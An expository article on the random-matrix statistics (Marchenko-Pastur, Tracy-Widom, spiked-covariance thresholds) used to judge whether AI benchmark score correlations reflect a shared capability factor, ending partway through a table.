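# Separating a Shared Capability Factor from Noise in AI Benchmark Correlations: The Spiked-Covariance Threshold and Its Limits

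## What it means to claim a shared capability factor

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers publish results on dozens of them, covering subjects such as competition mathematics, software repair and graduate-level science. The tasks differ widely, but a language model that scores near the top on one benchmark usually does so on another. Researchers often say that the benchmarks share a factor, meaning a single quantity that all the scores partly reflect, and some call that quantity general capability. How well the scores support these claims is partly a statistical question.

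### From a score matrix to eigenvalues

A score matrix has one row for each of n models and one column for each of p benchmarks. The invented example below has five models and three benchmarks, with scores in per cent.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 32 | 65 |
| B | 40 | 24 | 60 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 75 |
| D | 60 | 56 | 70 |
| E | 70 | 48 | 80 |

The science questions are easier than the coding tasks, and the models' scores on them vary less. Neither difference is relevant to whether the two benchmarks have anything in common, so the usual first step is to remove both by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Model E's mathematics score of 70 becomes 1.26, meaning it is 1.26 standard deviations above the mean, and its coding score of 48 becomes 0.63. The correlation between two benchmarks is the average product of their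 standardised scores (up to a divisor of n−1 instead of n). It is high when the same models do well on both. The correlation matrix collects the correlations for every pair of benchmarks.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Science | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |

A composite score combines the three columns by giving each benchmark a weight and adding up each model's weighted standardised scores. The squares of the weights must sum to 1, because otherwise larger weights alone could increase the composite's variance. The first eigenvector of the correlation matrix is the set of weights that spreads the models out most, and the first eigenvalue is the variance of the resulting composite. The second eigenvalue is the largest variance available, under the same constraint, to a composite uncorrelated with the first, and so on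 for all p eigenvalues.

In the example, the best weights are 0.59, 0.57 and 0.57, close to a plain average. The five models get composite scores of −1.47, −1.82, 0.36, 1.10 and 1.83, whose variance, 2.53, is the largest eigenvalue. The other two eigenvalues are 0.30 (coding minus science) and 0.17 (mathematics against the other two). The three eigenvalues sum to 3 because each standardised column has a variance of 1, so the first composite accounts for 84% of the total variance.

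These are sample eigenvalues, computed from five models. The population eigenvalues are those of the correlation matrix we would get from an unlimited supply of comparable models. If the benchmarks were uncorrelated in that population, every population eigenvalue would equal 1, since no choice of weights would spread the models more than any other. The sample eigenvalues would still scatter widely around 1 with only five models, so a value of 2.53 does not yet prove that the benchmarks share a factor.

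### The one-factor model

A composite is only arithmetic on the columns. The claim that the benchmarks share a factor needs a model of where the scores come from, and the simplest has one unobserved variable:

$$z_j = a_j f + u_j$$

Here $z_j$ is a model's standardised score on benchmark j, and f is the common factor, which has variance 1 and takes one value per model. The loading $a_j$ measures how strongly benchmark j depends on f. The specific part $u_j$ is the part of the score that benchmark j shares with no other benchmark, including measurement error. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives prompt phrasing and answer format as examples of what $u_j$ might include. The specific parts are uncorrelated with f and with each other.

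Each benchmark's variance of 1 therefore splits into $a_j^2$, which comes from the factor, and a specific variance of $1-a_j^2$. The correlation between benchmarks j and k is $a_j a_k$, because f is the only thing they share.

Loadings of 0.96, 0.84 and 0.84 reproduce the invented correlations exactly. This is not evidence for the model, because three free loadings can fit most sets of three positive correlations. The model can fail to fit when there are more correlations than loadings, as with four benchmarks (six correlations, four loadings) or twelve (66 correlations, twelve loadings).

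The eigenvalues are easiest to see when all pairs of benchmarks have the same correlation r, so that every loading is √r. Give each of the p benchmarks the weight 1/√p. The sum of the standardised scores has variance p + p(p−1)r, and the weights divide that by p, so the composite's variance is

$$\lambda_1 = 1 + (p-1)r.$$

Any set of weights that sums to zero cancels the factor and leaves only specific variance, 1−r. There are p−1 independent ways of doing that, so the other p−1 eigenvalues all equal 1−r. For twelve benchmarks the formula gives:

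| Correlation between every pair | Largest eigenvalue | Each of the other eleven | Largest as share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 8% |
| 0.10 | 2.10 | 0.90 | 18% |
| 0.30 | 4.30 | 0.70 | 36% |
| 0.50 | 6.50 | 0.50 | 54% |
| 0.79 | 9.69 | 0.21 | 81% |

The last row is close to a real case. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 model configurations, each a base model at one reasoning setting, on twelve benchmarks and found a mean rank correlation of 0.79 and a first eigenvalue of 9.53. The eigenvalue is slightly below 9.69 because the 0.79 is an average of rank correlations, which came out a little higher than the ordinary correlations behind the eigenvalue. In any correlation matrix, an equally weighted composite has variance 1 + (p−1) times the mean correlation, and the first eigenvalue can never be smaller than that. With an eigenvalue of 9.53, the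 mean ordinary correlation can therefore be at most about 0.78.

The formula also shows that a large eigenvalue need not mean a strong factor. Twelve benchmarks that correlate at 0.5 have a first eigenvalue of 6.5, and so do 56 benchmarks that correlate at 0.1. In the larger set, the factor explains only a tenth of each benchmark's variance, but these small contributions add up to a large eigenvalue because there are so many benchmarks.

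### Components are not factors

People often treat the first principal component, the composite with the largest variance, as an estimate of f. It maximises total variance, so it also includes variance specific to one benchmark. As Kearns points out, principal component analysis amounts to the factor model with the specific parts set to zero. Any effect peculiar to a benchmark's format then goes into the capability estimates, because the model has no separate term for it. Zhu chose factor analysis over principal component analysis for that reason.

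In the invented table, the first component has a variance of 2.53 out of 3, while the squared loadings of the common factor sum to 2.31. The difference of 0.22 is specific variance included in the component. If all p benchmarks correlate equally at r, the component's share of total variance exceeds the factor's by (1−r)/p. For twelve benchmarks correlating at 0.79, that is under two percentage points, which is small enough to ignore. At a correlation of 0.1, the component accounts for 18% of the variance and the factor for 10%. At a correlation of zero there is no common factor, but the component still accounts for 8%, because every table has a first principal component, even a table of random numbers.

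Percentages from the two methods also have different denominators. Zhu reports that the first component explains 79.4% of total variance and that the first factor explains 74.5% of common variance, which is the variance that the extracted factors explain together. The 74.5% comes from a three-factor solution. A one-factor solution would give 100% for any data, so a high share of common variance is informative only when the number of extracted factors is known.

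### The positive manifold

People have inferred a common cause from correlated test scores for well over a century. The psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *General Intelligence*, compared boys at a preparatory school on four subjects, on telling musical pitches apart, and on musical talent. All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 between pitch and music to 0.83 between Classics and French. Psychologists call a set of all-positive correlations between tests a positive manifold. The first eigenvalue of Spearman's table, which he did not compute, is 4.10 out of a possible 6.

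Spearman also noticed that the correlations kept nearly the same order in each row. Whichever subject he started from, Classics tended to correlate with it most and pitch or music least. The one-factor model predicts this, because if every correlation is a product $a_j a_k$, then each row is a multiple of the same list of loadings. So he had more evidence than the fact that the correlations were positive, although his main pitch correlation was based on only 22 boys.

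Positive weights alone are weaker evidence than they may look. When all correlations are positive, a theorem of the mathematician Oskar Perron guarantees that the weights in the first eigenvector are all positive too. The research organisation Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on AI scores and found positive weights throughout the first component. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* presents this as the analysis finding "a single 'general capability' component". To the extent that the benchmarks' correlations are all positive, the weights had to be positive. The informative result is that the component accounts for about half the variance.

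### Three claims behind one word

Spearman wrote that a correlation beyond chance "may be forthwith assumed to indicate and measure something common" to the two series. He allowed that what they had in common could take different forms. Two people's fortunes rise and fall together if both hold shares in the same stock, whereas the weather might follow sunspots through a complicated set of intermediate forces. He thought the distinction superficial. A few pages later he concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities are "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function". By then he had made three claims: that the measures correlate, that they have something in common, and that what they have in common is a fundamental function. Writing about AI still uses the word "factor" for all three.

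The weakest claim is that the scores are not independent. The contrary model is that each benchmark measures a separate ability and that these abilities are uncorrelated. *AI Cartography* (2026) presents this model as a baseline and describes it as the naive assumption behind many leaderboards. An eigenvalue larger than chance could produce is direct evidence against the model, provided the method used to calculate what chance could produce suits the data.

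A further claim is that one dimension summarises the scores. For example, suppose six coding benchmarks and six science benchmarks have correlations of 0.6 within each group and 0.3 across the groups. Every correlation is positive, and the first eigenvalue is 5.8, nearly half the total variance. But the second eigenvalue is 2.2, because some models do well on coding and only moderately on science, a difference that a single number doesn't show. Defending a one-number summary therefore requires examining the remaining eigenvalues and deciding how much lost information is tolerable for the summary's purpose.

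The strongest claim is that one capability causes the scores. The correlation matrix alone cannot establish this, because the equation for $z_j$ holds whatever f represents. If f were release date or training compute, with suitable loadings, the correlations would be identical. Epoch AI illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work to improve, but developers do all of that work because customers want all the abilities. Benchmark scores look roughly the same in both worlds.

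*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) borrows a version of this distinction from the study of human intelligence, where the general factor is traditionally called g. Psychometric g is the first principal component of scores on a battery of tests, and hardly anyone disputes this statistical regularity. Psychological g is a causal entity that would explain why the scores correlate, and psychologists have argued about it since Spearman. Several rival theories accept psychometric g but reject psychological g.

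*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 language models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors whose eigenvalues exceed those of random or permuted data of the same shape, kept one factor. That factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and the paper calls this "strong evidence" for a general capability factor. The result is strong evidence that the scores are not independent and decent evidence that one number summarises those ten benchmarks, but the analysis did not test whether a capability produced the pattern.

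### What rests on the stronger claims

The distinction matters because single-number indices need more than the claim that benchmark scores are related; they need at least the claim that one dimension is a good summary. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They write that their model assumes a single number can cleanly capture capabilities, "which is of course not the case", and that they adopted this assumption for simplicity, to see whether the results would be informative. This seems a reasonable trade-off for comparing models on existing tasks, and anyone can check how far a model's actual scores depart from those the index predicts.

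Forecasts require a stronger assumption, that benchmarks which do not exist yet will line up along the same dimension as the present ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to select an indicator, estimate its rate of change, and solve for the date when it crosses a threshold. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year on their scale, and extrapolate to a score of around 4.4 by October 2028, a projection they call naive. If the assumption fails, that score has no meaning for future systems.

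In the deep world, whatever raises today's scores raises the underlying ability, which carries over to tasks that nobody has thought to test. In the contingent world, the index could rise along the same line for as long as developers kept working on each improvement separately, but a new task would benefit only after someone had worked on it. Anyone who wants to know whether a high-scoring model can do a job that no benchmark covers needs to know which world is closer to reality, and a large first eigenvalue can't settle this because it occurs in both.

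## How large an eigenvalue noise alone produces

To test the weakest of the three claims, that benchmark scores are not independent, we need to know what eigenvalues independent scores would produce. Their population eigenvalues would all equal 1, but the largest sample eigenvalue would exceed 1 in practically every table.

### Why independent benchmarks give eigenvalues above 1

Two benchmarks are enough to show why noise alone raises the largest eigenvalue above 1. If their sample correlation is r, the two eigenvalues are 1+|r| and 1−|r|. The absolute value appears because the weights can take either sign. The sum of the two standardised scores has the larger variance if chance makes r positive, and the difference does if r is negative. For two unrelated benchmarks and 96 models, r has a standard deviation of about 0.10, so |r| averages about 0.08 and the largest eigenvalue averages about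 1.08.

Noise alone produces 66 chance correlations among twelve benchmarks. If someone fixed a composite's weights before seeing the scores, the composite's variance across 96 models would usually fall within 0.15 of 1. But the first eigenvector's weights are fitted to the same scores they are applied to, so they reflect all 66 chance correlations together.

A geometric argument gives the size of the effect. Treat a composite's scores for the n models as a vector. With weights fixed in advance, its length is about √n. Choosing the weights afterwards can add about √p, since there are p of them to adjust. The variance is the squared length divided by n, so the largest eigenvalue should be near

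$$\frac{(\sqrt n+\sqrt p)^2}{n} = \left(1+\sqrt{p/n}\right)^2.$$

Noise alone spreads the sample eigenvalues widely when the table has few rows per column. Johnstone (2001), in *On the Distribution of the Largest Eigenvalue in Principal Components Analysis*, drew one 10×10 table of independent normal numbers and got sample eigenvalues ranging from 0.003 to 3.07, although every population eigenvalue was 1.

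### The Marchenko-Pastur law

In 1967 the mathematicians Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out how all the sample eigenvalues spread, not just the largest. Let n and p both grow while the aspect ratio γ = p/n settles to a constant. For independent columns of variance 1, the sample eigenvalues then fill a fixed range, the bulk, with density

$$f(x)=\frac{\sqrt{(b-x)(x-a)}}{2\pi\gamma x},\qquad a=(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2,\quad b=(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2.$$

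The upper end b is the Marchenko-Pastur edge, which agrees with the geometric argument. (Some authors, including Johnstone, define γ as n/p, which replaces γ with 1/γ in the formulas.) The width of the bulk depends only on γ. In classical statistics, p is fixed and n grows, so γ goes to zero and both ends approach 1, but slowly. At 25 models per benchmark, the bulk still runs from 0.64 to 1.44, and with twelve benchmarks it would take about 5,000 models to bring the upper edge down to 1.1.

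For 12 benchmarks and 96 models, γ is 0.125 and the bulk runs from 0.42 to 1.83. A first eigenvalue of 1.7 would therefore be no evidence that the benchmarks share anything.

Tables of single questions usually have far more columns than rows. The table in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) has 391 questions and 24 models, so γ is 16.3 and the edge is 25.4. The edge is this high because 24 models can give at most 23 non-zero eigenvalues once we subtract the column means, and these must account for a total variance of 391. They therefore average 17 even if no two questions have anything in common. When γ exceeds 1, the law puts the remaining fraction of eigenvalues, 1−1/γ, at exactly zero.

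The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the proportion of eigenvalues in each range, so it would allow a few to lie beyond the edge. A separate theorem establishes that the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge when the columns are independent. A shared factor barely affects the proportions. Féral and Péché (2008), in *The largest eigenvalues of sample covariance matrices for a spiked population*, note that the bulk keeps its shape when a fixed number of population eigenvalues differ from 1. A good fit between the bulk and the Marchenko-Pastur curve therefore can't show whether a factor exists, and the evidence has to come from the largest eigenvalues.

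### What the law assumes

The hypothesis being tested is that the columns are independent. An eigenvalue above the edge is evidence against independence only if the other assumptions hold, and some of them are doubtful for benchmark data.

The rows must be independent, meaning that each model is a fresh draw. Suppose a table of 96 models consisted of 48 models, each entered twice. The correlations would be the same as those of the 48 models, so the right edge for twelve benchmarks would be 2.25, not 1.83. Near-copies also raise the edge, but by less.

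The columns must also have equal variance. If one unstandardised benchmark has variance 4 and the others have variance 1, the population covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of 4 even with no shared factor. If all columns have the same variance σ², the bulk keeps its shape and both ends are multiplied by σ². Standardising the columns makes their variances equal, but it has a drawback described below.

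Johnstone reports that the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge only if the entries have mean zero and a finite fourth moment, that is, a finite average fourth power. A finite fourth moment requires extreme scores to be rare enough. Accuracy scores between 0 and 100% always meet this requirement because they are bounded. The condition doesn't determine how large a table must be for the limit to be a good approximation, and a few extreme models can matter a great deal in a small table.

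Finally, n and p must both be large, or the formula can fail badly. For the invented table in the previous section, with three benchmarks and five models, the formula gives an edge of 3.15. No eigenvalue could exceed that, because the eigenvalues of a three-column correlation matrix sum to 3.

The Marchenko-Pastur law is a surprisingly good approximation at more ordinary sizes. In *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, Braeken and van Assen (2017) simulated 1,000 data sets, each with ten uncorrelated variables and 300 observations. The average eigenvalue at each position, from first to last, was practically indistinguishable from the value the law predicts.

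### Fluctuations at the edge

The edge is where the largest noise eigenvalue ends up in the limit. In a finite table it lands somewhere nearby, and a test needs to know how far it can stray. Johnstone proved the result for normal data. Write $\ell_1$ for n times the largest sample eigenvalue, and define a centre and a scale:

$$\mu=(\sqrt{n-1}+\sqrt p)^2,\qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\mu}\,\bigl((n-1)^{-1/2}+p^{-1/2}\bigr)^{1/3}.$$

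As the table grows, the distribution of $(\ell_1-\mu)/\sigma$ approaches the Tracy-Widom law, which Craig Tracy and Harold Widom had already found as the limit for the largest eigenvalue of a different kind of random matrix. It has a mean of −1.21, a standard deviation of 1.27, and a longer tail on the right. Its 95th percentile is 0.98 and its 99th percentile is 2.02. If n is smaller than p, the same formulas apply with n and p swapped.

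Because the mean is negative, the largest noise eigenvalue usually falls below the centre, μ. In Johnstone's simulations, it was below μ in about 80% of cases and below μ+σ in about 95%.

The largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates by an amount of order $n^{-2/3}$, which shrinks faster than the $n^{-1/2}$ error of an average over n observations. Johnstone gives a heuristic reason. The Marchenko-Pastur density falls to zero like a square root near its upper edge, so the fraction of eigenvalues within a distance d of the edge is proportional to $d^{3/2}$. The largest of the p eigenvalues should sit roughly where that fraction equals 1/p, which gives a distance of order $p^{-2/3}$. Because p grows in proportion to n, this distance is also of order $n^{-2/3}$.

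The theorem does not require normally distributed entries. Féral and Péché recall a proof that covers independent entries whose distributions are symmetric and whose high moments do not grow too fast. Later versions drop the symmetry requirement, which matters here because benchmark scores are often skewed.

### Twelve benchmarks and 96 models

Subtracting the column means uses up one row, so the 96 models count as 95. The formulas then give μ = 173.2 and σ = 9.63. Dividing both by 95 converts them to eigenvalue units, giving a centre of 1.82 and a scale of 0.101. The largest noise eigenvalue should average about 1.70, exceed 1.92 in 5% of tables, and exceed 2.03 in 1%.

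Zhu found by simulation that the corresponding 95% point for this shape is 1.79, which is below 1.92 and even below the edge.

The Tracy-Widom law is a limit, so it is only approximate for a finite table, but the error is much too small to explain the gap of 0.12. Ma (2012), in *Accuracy of the Tracy-Widom limits for the extreme eigenvalues*, measured this error and reduced it from order $\min(n,p)^{-1/3}$ to order $\min(n,p)^{-2/3}$ by replacing n−1 and p in Johnstone's formulas with n−½ and p−½. In 40,000 simulated tables with 20 rows and five columns, 95.4% of the largest eigenvalues fell below the nominal 95% point, compared with 96.2% under the old constants. For twelve benchmarks and 96 models, the new constants lower the 95% point from 1.92 to 1.91. Even with only two to five columns, Ma found that the rescaled 95% point was usually within 10% of the exact one, and an error of that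 size would change the eigenvalue here by about 0.01.

Most of the gap comes from standardisation. Johnstone's theorem applies to covariance matrices of columns whose true variance is 1, but their sample variances differ from 1 by chance. With 96 models, the sample variances have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the most variable of twelve benchmarks will typically have a sample variance near 1.25. The first eigenvector of a covariance matrix can give more weight to that benchmark and capture the extra variance. In a correlation matrix, every column has a sample variance of exactly 1, so there is no such extra variance to capture and the largest eigenvalue is smaller.

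Johnstone acknowledges that the theorem does not directly apply to correlations. As a workaround, he proposes multiplying each standardised column by an independent random length, which restores the variation in length that standardising removed, and then using the Tracy-Widom law as before. This is valid, but the test result then depends partly on random numbers unrelated to the scores. The problem disappears for very large tables, because the largest eigenvalue of a noise correlation matrix converges to the same edge.

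Simulation is the better choice for tables of this size. Zhu gets reference eigenvalues by repeatedly drawing independent normal scores for 96 models on twelve benchmarks and computing the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. This accounts for the centring, the standardisation and the finite size of the table. Ali also treats the edge as a large-matrix limit and, when testing repeated answers from a single model, compares the result with 1,000 simulated matrices of the same size. *Considering Horn's Parallel Analysis from a Random Matrix Theory Point of View* (Saccenti and Timmerman, 2016) shows that, for covariance matrices, testing the first component by simulation (parallel analysis) is equivalent to a Tracy-Widom test.

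A simulation's results depend on its assumptions. If it draws 96 independent models but the real ones are near-copies of each other, its 95% point will be too low, and running more repetitions won't correct the error.

A first eigenvalue of 9.53 is far above 1.79, 1.83 and 1.92, so the choice between them does not matter here. It would matter for an eigenvalue of 1.85, which is above the edge and significant by simulation but not by the Tracy-Widom formula. With very few models, even the way of counting rows changes the edge. Ali's edge of 25.4 counts all 24 models as rows, and counting 23, to allow for the centring, would raise it to 26.2.

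### Why "keep eigenvalues above 1" keeps noise

A popular rule, usually credited to the psychologist Henry Kaiser, retains every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1. Braeken and van Assen note that it is the default in common statistical packages such as SPSS and SAS, although simulation studies have repeatedly found that it doesn't work. The rule makes sense for population eigenvalues, since a real factor should explain more variance than a single variable.

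Under pure noise, sample eigenvalues scatter to both sides of 1, so roughly half of them exceed a cutoff of 1. For four matrix shapes, the table gives the bulk and the average number of noise eigenvalues above 1, calculated from the Marchenko-Pastur density.

| Columns | Models or people | Bulk | Noise eigenvalues above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 0.67 to 1.40 | about 5 |
| 12 | 96 | 0.42 to 1.83 | 5 or 6 |
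| 44 | 60 | 0.02 to 3.45 | about 18 |
| 391 | 24 | 9.2 to 25.4 | all 23 that are not zero |

More data does not cure this. As n grows, the noise eigenvalues crowd closer to 1, but about half of them remain above it.

According to a commentary in Psychometrika, Kaiser's rule was meant for a population, and the psychologist John Horn wanted to subtract the part of each eigenvalue that comes from sampling error and the "capitalization" on it. In an example he published in the same journal in 1965, with 65 variables and 297 subjects, 16 eigenvalues exceeded 1 but only nine exceeded those of random data.

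Pure noise of that shape would give about 29 eigenvalues above 1, more than Horn's real data did. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix have a fixed sum, so a strong factor leaves less variance for the rest. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, the noise eigenvalues scatter around 1−r instead of 1, and the largest is close to (1−r)(1+√γ)². Kaiser's rule starts to keep noise when that product exceeds 1, which for twelve benchmarks and 96 models happens when r is below about 0.45. The benchmarks in Zhu's table correlate far more strongly, and Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis both keep one factor there.

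With 44 benchmarks and 60 models, the correlation would have to be above 0.71 for the rule to be safe. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues (2026) recovered eight factors from a data set of this size, using Kaiser's rule together with a threshold for cumulative variance. If a single factor accounted for half of every benchmark's variance and the rest were noise, a table of this size would have about eight eigenvalues above 1, one from the factor and about seven from noise. One factor plus noise could therefore produce roughly the reported count, but this does not show that seven of the eight factors are spurious, since the real correlations are surely less uniform.

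### Tracy-Widom, Gaussian or bootstrap

The Tracy-Widom law also applies to some tables that contain a shared factor. *Tracy-Widom, Gaussian, and Bootstrap* (Dörnemann and Lopes, 2025) explains when each available approximation for the largest sample eigenvalue is appropriate. The choice depends on where the largest population eigenvalue lies relative to the detection threshold, which is 1+√γ when all the other population eigenvalues equal 1.

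Below the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue follows the Tracy-Widom law, with fluctuations of order $n^{-2/3}$, as if the factor were absent. Above the threshold, it follows a normal distribution, with larger fluctuations of order $n^{-1/2}$. Very close to the threshold, it may follow neither distribution. The width of this zone is of order $n^{-1/3}$, which is 0.22 for 96 models. The theory does not determine the constant multiplying $n^{-1/3}$, so this value indicates only that the zone may not be negligible for a typical leaderboard.

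The ordinary bootstrap often fails below the threshold. It redraws models from the table with replacement, recomputes the largest eigenvalue each time, and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty. It treats the observed table as the population, but the observed eigenvalues are already more spread out than the true ones. For twelve unrelated benchmarks and 96 models, it would start from a largest eigenvalue of around 1.6 or 1.7 when the true value is 1.

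Dörnemann and Lopes propose first testing whether the top population eigenvalue is above the threshold. Their statistic is the gap between the two largest sample eigenvalues, divided by an estimate of its typical size under the Tracy-Widom law. A large value indicates that the top population eigenvalue is above the threshold. Otherwise, their modified bootstrap estimates the population eigenvalues, caps them at the threshold, and draws new normal data using the capped values. They prove that this bootstrap works below the threshold, which no earlier bootstrap method could guarantee.

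The proofs require independent rows, an aspect ratio that tends to a constant other than 1, and scores that are linear combinations of independent variables with bounded high moments. The user also has to choose a margin around the threshold within which the test doesn't have to decide. In simulations with 600 rows and 400 columns, the test gave false alarms at about the intended rate of 5%. When the top three population eigenvalues were 2.5, 1.5 and 1.3 and the rest were 1, it detected the eigenvalue of 2.5 in 96% of trials, compared with 42% for an established statistic based on the ratio of successive gaps. The test still worked well on data with heavier tails than the proofs allow. However, those tables are much larger than a leaderboard with twelve benchmarks, and for a small table of correlations, simulating the null model directly is simpler and requires less theory.

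Failure to reject in the gap test does not establish that benchmarks are independent. When the top three population eigenvalues were 1.5, 1.5 and 1.3, the test rejected in only 5% of trials, the same rate as for pure noise, even though the columns were not pure noise. This is correct behaviour, because all three eigenvalues lie below the threshold of 1.82 for that shape.

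## The threshold at which a shared factor becomes visible

A shared factor can be too weak to move the largest sample eigenvalue. In large tables, how strong it must be to do so depends only on the table's aspect ratio.

### The spiked model

The result belongs to a model that Johnstone proposed in 2001, in which all but a fixed number of the population eigenvalues are equal. With one factor and noise of variance 1, the population covariance matrix is

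$$\Sigma = I + \theta\, v v^{\top}.$$

Here I is the identity matrix, which describes p uncorrelated columns of variance 1, and v is a list of p weights whose squares sum to 1. The composite with weights v has variance 1+θ, and every composite uncorrelated with it has variance 1. The largest population eigenvalue, the spike, is therefore 1+θ, and the other p−1 are 1. θ is the variance the factor adds divided by the noise variance. If the noise had variance 0.5 and the factor added 1, θ would be 2.

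Benchmarks that all correlate equally at r fit this model after a change of units. Their first population eigenvalue is 1+(p−1)r and the others are 1−r. Dividing by 1−r turns the noise variance into 1 and the first eigenvalue into 1+θ, with

$$\theta = \frac{pr}{1-r}.$$

Twelve benchmarks that correlate at 0.1 have θ = 1.33. If the loadings differ, the specific variances also differ, and the model is only an approximation.

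### The transition

Baik and Silverstein (2006), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, asked how large a population eigenvalue has to be to affect the sample eigenvalues, how many of them it pulls up, and where they end up. One large population eigenvalue pulls up at most one sample eigenvalue. As n and p grow with p/n tending to γ, the largest sample eigenvalue tends to

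$$\lambda_1 \to \begin{cases}(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2 & \text{if } \theta\le\sqrt\gamma,\\[2pt] (1+\theta)\left(1+\dfrac{\gamma}{\theta}\right) & \text{if } \theta>\sqrt\gamma.\end{cases}$$

When a factor's strength θ is at or below √γ, the largest sample eigenvalue stays at the Marchenko-Pastur edge, where it would be with noise alone. A stronger factor moves one eigenvalue above the bulk, to (1+θ)(1+γ/θ), which is always larger than the population eigenvalue of 1+θ.

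Once θ exceeds √γ, the eigenvalue tends to a value (θ−√γ)²/θ above the edge, a tiny distance when θ is close to √γ. For twelve benchmarks and 96 models, the threshold √γ is 0.354 and the edge is 1.83. A factor with θ = 0.5 is 41% stronger than the threshold, but its eigenvalue tends only to 1.88.

Baik and Silverstein compared the limits with simulated tables. For one table of normal data with 200 rows and 100 columns, the formula predicted sample eigenvalues of 4.67 and 3.75 from population eigenvalues of 4 and 3. The simulation gave 4.66 and 3.55, so the formula is already useful at that size.

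The change of behaviour at √γ is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who discovered it in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005). Their proof covers normal data with complex-valued entries, for which the necessary integrals are tractable, and they conjectured that real data would have the same threshold. Baik and Silverstein proved the limits above for real and complex data, without assuming normality. *Asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for a large dimensional spiked covariance model* (Paul, 2007) found that, for real normal data, the eigenvectors have a transition too. *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2009) extended both transitions to a much wider class of random matrices.

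In a finite table, the change happens gradually across the zone that Dörnemann and Lopes describe around the threshold. Bloemendal and Virág (2011), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, worked out how the largest eigenvalue of real-valued data behaves there. The zone's width, as a fraction of √γ, is of order $(n^{-1/2}+p^{-1/2})^{2/3}$, so it depends on p as well as n. With twelve benchmarks and 96 models, this fraction is 0.53. Applied on each side of the threshold, it would spread the transition over roughly θ = 0.17 to θ = 0.54.

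### Why the threshold is √γ

The factor can become visible even when its own variance, 1+θ, is below the edge, because the first eigenvector does not have to point exactly along the factor. It can tilt towards noise that happens to correlate with the factor in this sample, which increases the variance along it. For twelve benchmarks and 96 models, 1+θ exceeds the edge only when θ is above 0.83, more than twice the true threshold.

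To calculate the gain, rotate the columns so that the first one is the factor composite, with variance 1+θ, and the other p−1 are pure noise. Let $\mu_i$ be the sample eigenvalues of the noise columns alone, which fill the bulk. In any sample, the factor composite has a small chance covariance $b_i$ with each noise composite, and $b_i^2$ averages $(1+\theta)\mu_i/n$. An eigenvalue λ outside the bulk then has to satisfy

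$$\lambda = (1+\theta)+\sum_i\frac{b_i^2}{\lambda-\mu_i}\approx(1+\theta)\bigl[1+\gamma\, g(\lambda)\bigr],$$

where g(λ) is the average of μ/(λ−μ) over the bulk. Each term of the sum is the variance gained by leaning towards one noise composite. The terms are largest for noise composites whose eigenvalues are close to λ.

The Marchenko-Pastur law gives a second relation between the same quantities, λ = (1+1/g)(1+γg). Both relations hold only if g(λ) = 1/θ, and substituting this into either one gives the formula λ = (1+θ)(1+γ/θ).

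The function g(λ) falls as λ moves away from the bulk, so it is largest at the edge, where it equals 1/√γ. This value is finite because the noise eigenvalues thin out towards the edge. The equation g(λ) = 1/θ therefore has a solution outside the bulk only if 1/θ is less than 1/√γ, so the threshold is θ = √γ. For a weaker factor, 1/θ is larger than g(λ) everywhere outside the bulk, and no eigenvalue separates.

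When Baik and colleagues published the result, they wrote that the critical value came from the details of the computation and that they did not yet have an intuitive reason for it. The argument above follows the outline of the proof in Johnstone and Yang (2018), *Notes on asymptotics of sample eigenstructure for spiked covariance models*. Nadler (2008) had already derived the same formulas with elementary linear algebra in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*.

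### Detected factors with poor loadings

An eigenvalue above the edge indicates that a factor exists. To say which benchmarks depend on it, we also need the first eigenvector to be close to the true direction v. The usual measure is the squared overlap, the square of the cosine of the angle between the two. It is 1 if the estimated weights are exactly right and close to 0 if they are unrelated to the true ones. Above the threshold it tends to

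$$\frac{1-\gamma/\theta^2}{1+\gamma/\theta},$$

and at or below the threshold it tends to zero. Johnstone and Yang prove this without assuming normal data.

At the threshold the formula gives zero, so a factor that only just separates from the bulk has an eigenvector almost unrelated to its true loadings. This happens because the first eigenvector's weight on each noise composite is proportional to $b_i/(\lambda-\mu_i)$. The sum of the squares of these weights grows without limit as $\lambda$ approaches the edge of the bulk, so the eigenvector becomes almost entirely noise.

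The table applies the formulas to twelve equally correlated benchmarks and 96 models. The eigenvalues are in units of the noise variance, and multiplying them by 1−r makes them comparable with those of a correlation matrix. The last column gives the squared correlation between the models' composite scores and the factor, which equals (θ²−γ)/(θ²+θ) above the threshold.

| θ | Correlation r | Largest sample eigenvalue | Squared overlap of weights | Squared correlation of scores with factor |
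|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.016 | 1.83 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.032 | 1.84 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 1.88 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
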